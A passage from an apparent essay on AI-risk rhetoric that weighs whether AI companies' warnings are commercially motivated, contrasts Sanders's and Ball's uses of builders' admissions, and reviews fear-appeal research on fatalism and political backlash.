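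Critics on the right make a similar charge. In a piece about Coxon's media appearances, the Daily Wire asked who gains from "AI hysteria". Coxon had already said that his posts were not a marketing stunt, but he could be expected to say so whether or not they were. The events that followed are better evidence of who gains. Share prices fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as investors considered how a slowdown would affect demand for chips and data centres. Trump attacked Amodei personally. Sanders used the companies' warnings in his case for a ban, saying in a statement from his office that their leaders publicly acknowledge that the technology "is escaping their control".

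The September episode counts against the simplest version of the charge, that fear is good for business, because if the warning was advertising, it was expensive in the short run. The episode does not show that the companies had no commercial motive. Companies can misjudge their advertising, and a reputation for building something immensely powerful may still help them raise money. None of the experiments or polls tested motives.

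Sanders and Ball both distrust large technology companies, but they use AI builders' admissions of danger in opposite ways. Sanders relies on the builders' authority when he says that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Ball thinks this authority is the problem. A politician who argues as Sanders does will be in an awkward position if the builders later announce that they have eliminated the danger.

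### Fear, fatalism and backlash

In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the belief that doom is inevitable was both false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who see no way out will not look for one. He also blamed sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for using language that recalled religion or science fiction, which he thought made a backlash inevitable. Such language is hard to avoid. His own essay begins with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*, and Coxon told Fox News in September that AI was "basically out of science fiction".

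Research gives some reason to doubt that frightening messages usually make people give up. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined studies with 27,372 participants in total. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of those who did not. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and the paper found no circumstances in which they backfired.

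Most of those messages were about things like smoking or vaccination, where a person can benefit by acting alone. Nobody can protect themselves from a superintelligence by changing their habits, so extinction warnings may produce more fatalism than health warnings do. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether people who hear the warning become less willing to vote, campaign or work on the problem. Hoes and Gilardi's results on concern are not enough to settle this, because a person can be very concerned and do nothing.

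The evidence on backlash is also mostly anecdotal. Trump's posts look like the reaction Amodei had predicted, but Amodei's September essay was comparatively restrained. It warned of a botnet rather than extinction and proposed evaluators rather than a ban. Trump still called it part of a hoax, responding to a more dramatic claim than the essay made. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, attacked the same essay from the other side, noting Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. A warning moderate enough for one audience may seem evasive to another, particularly when the person giving it intends to keep building the technology.
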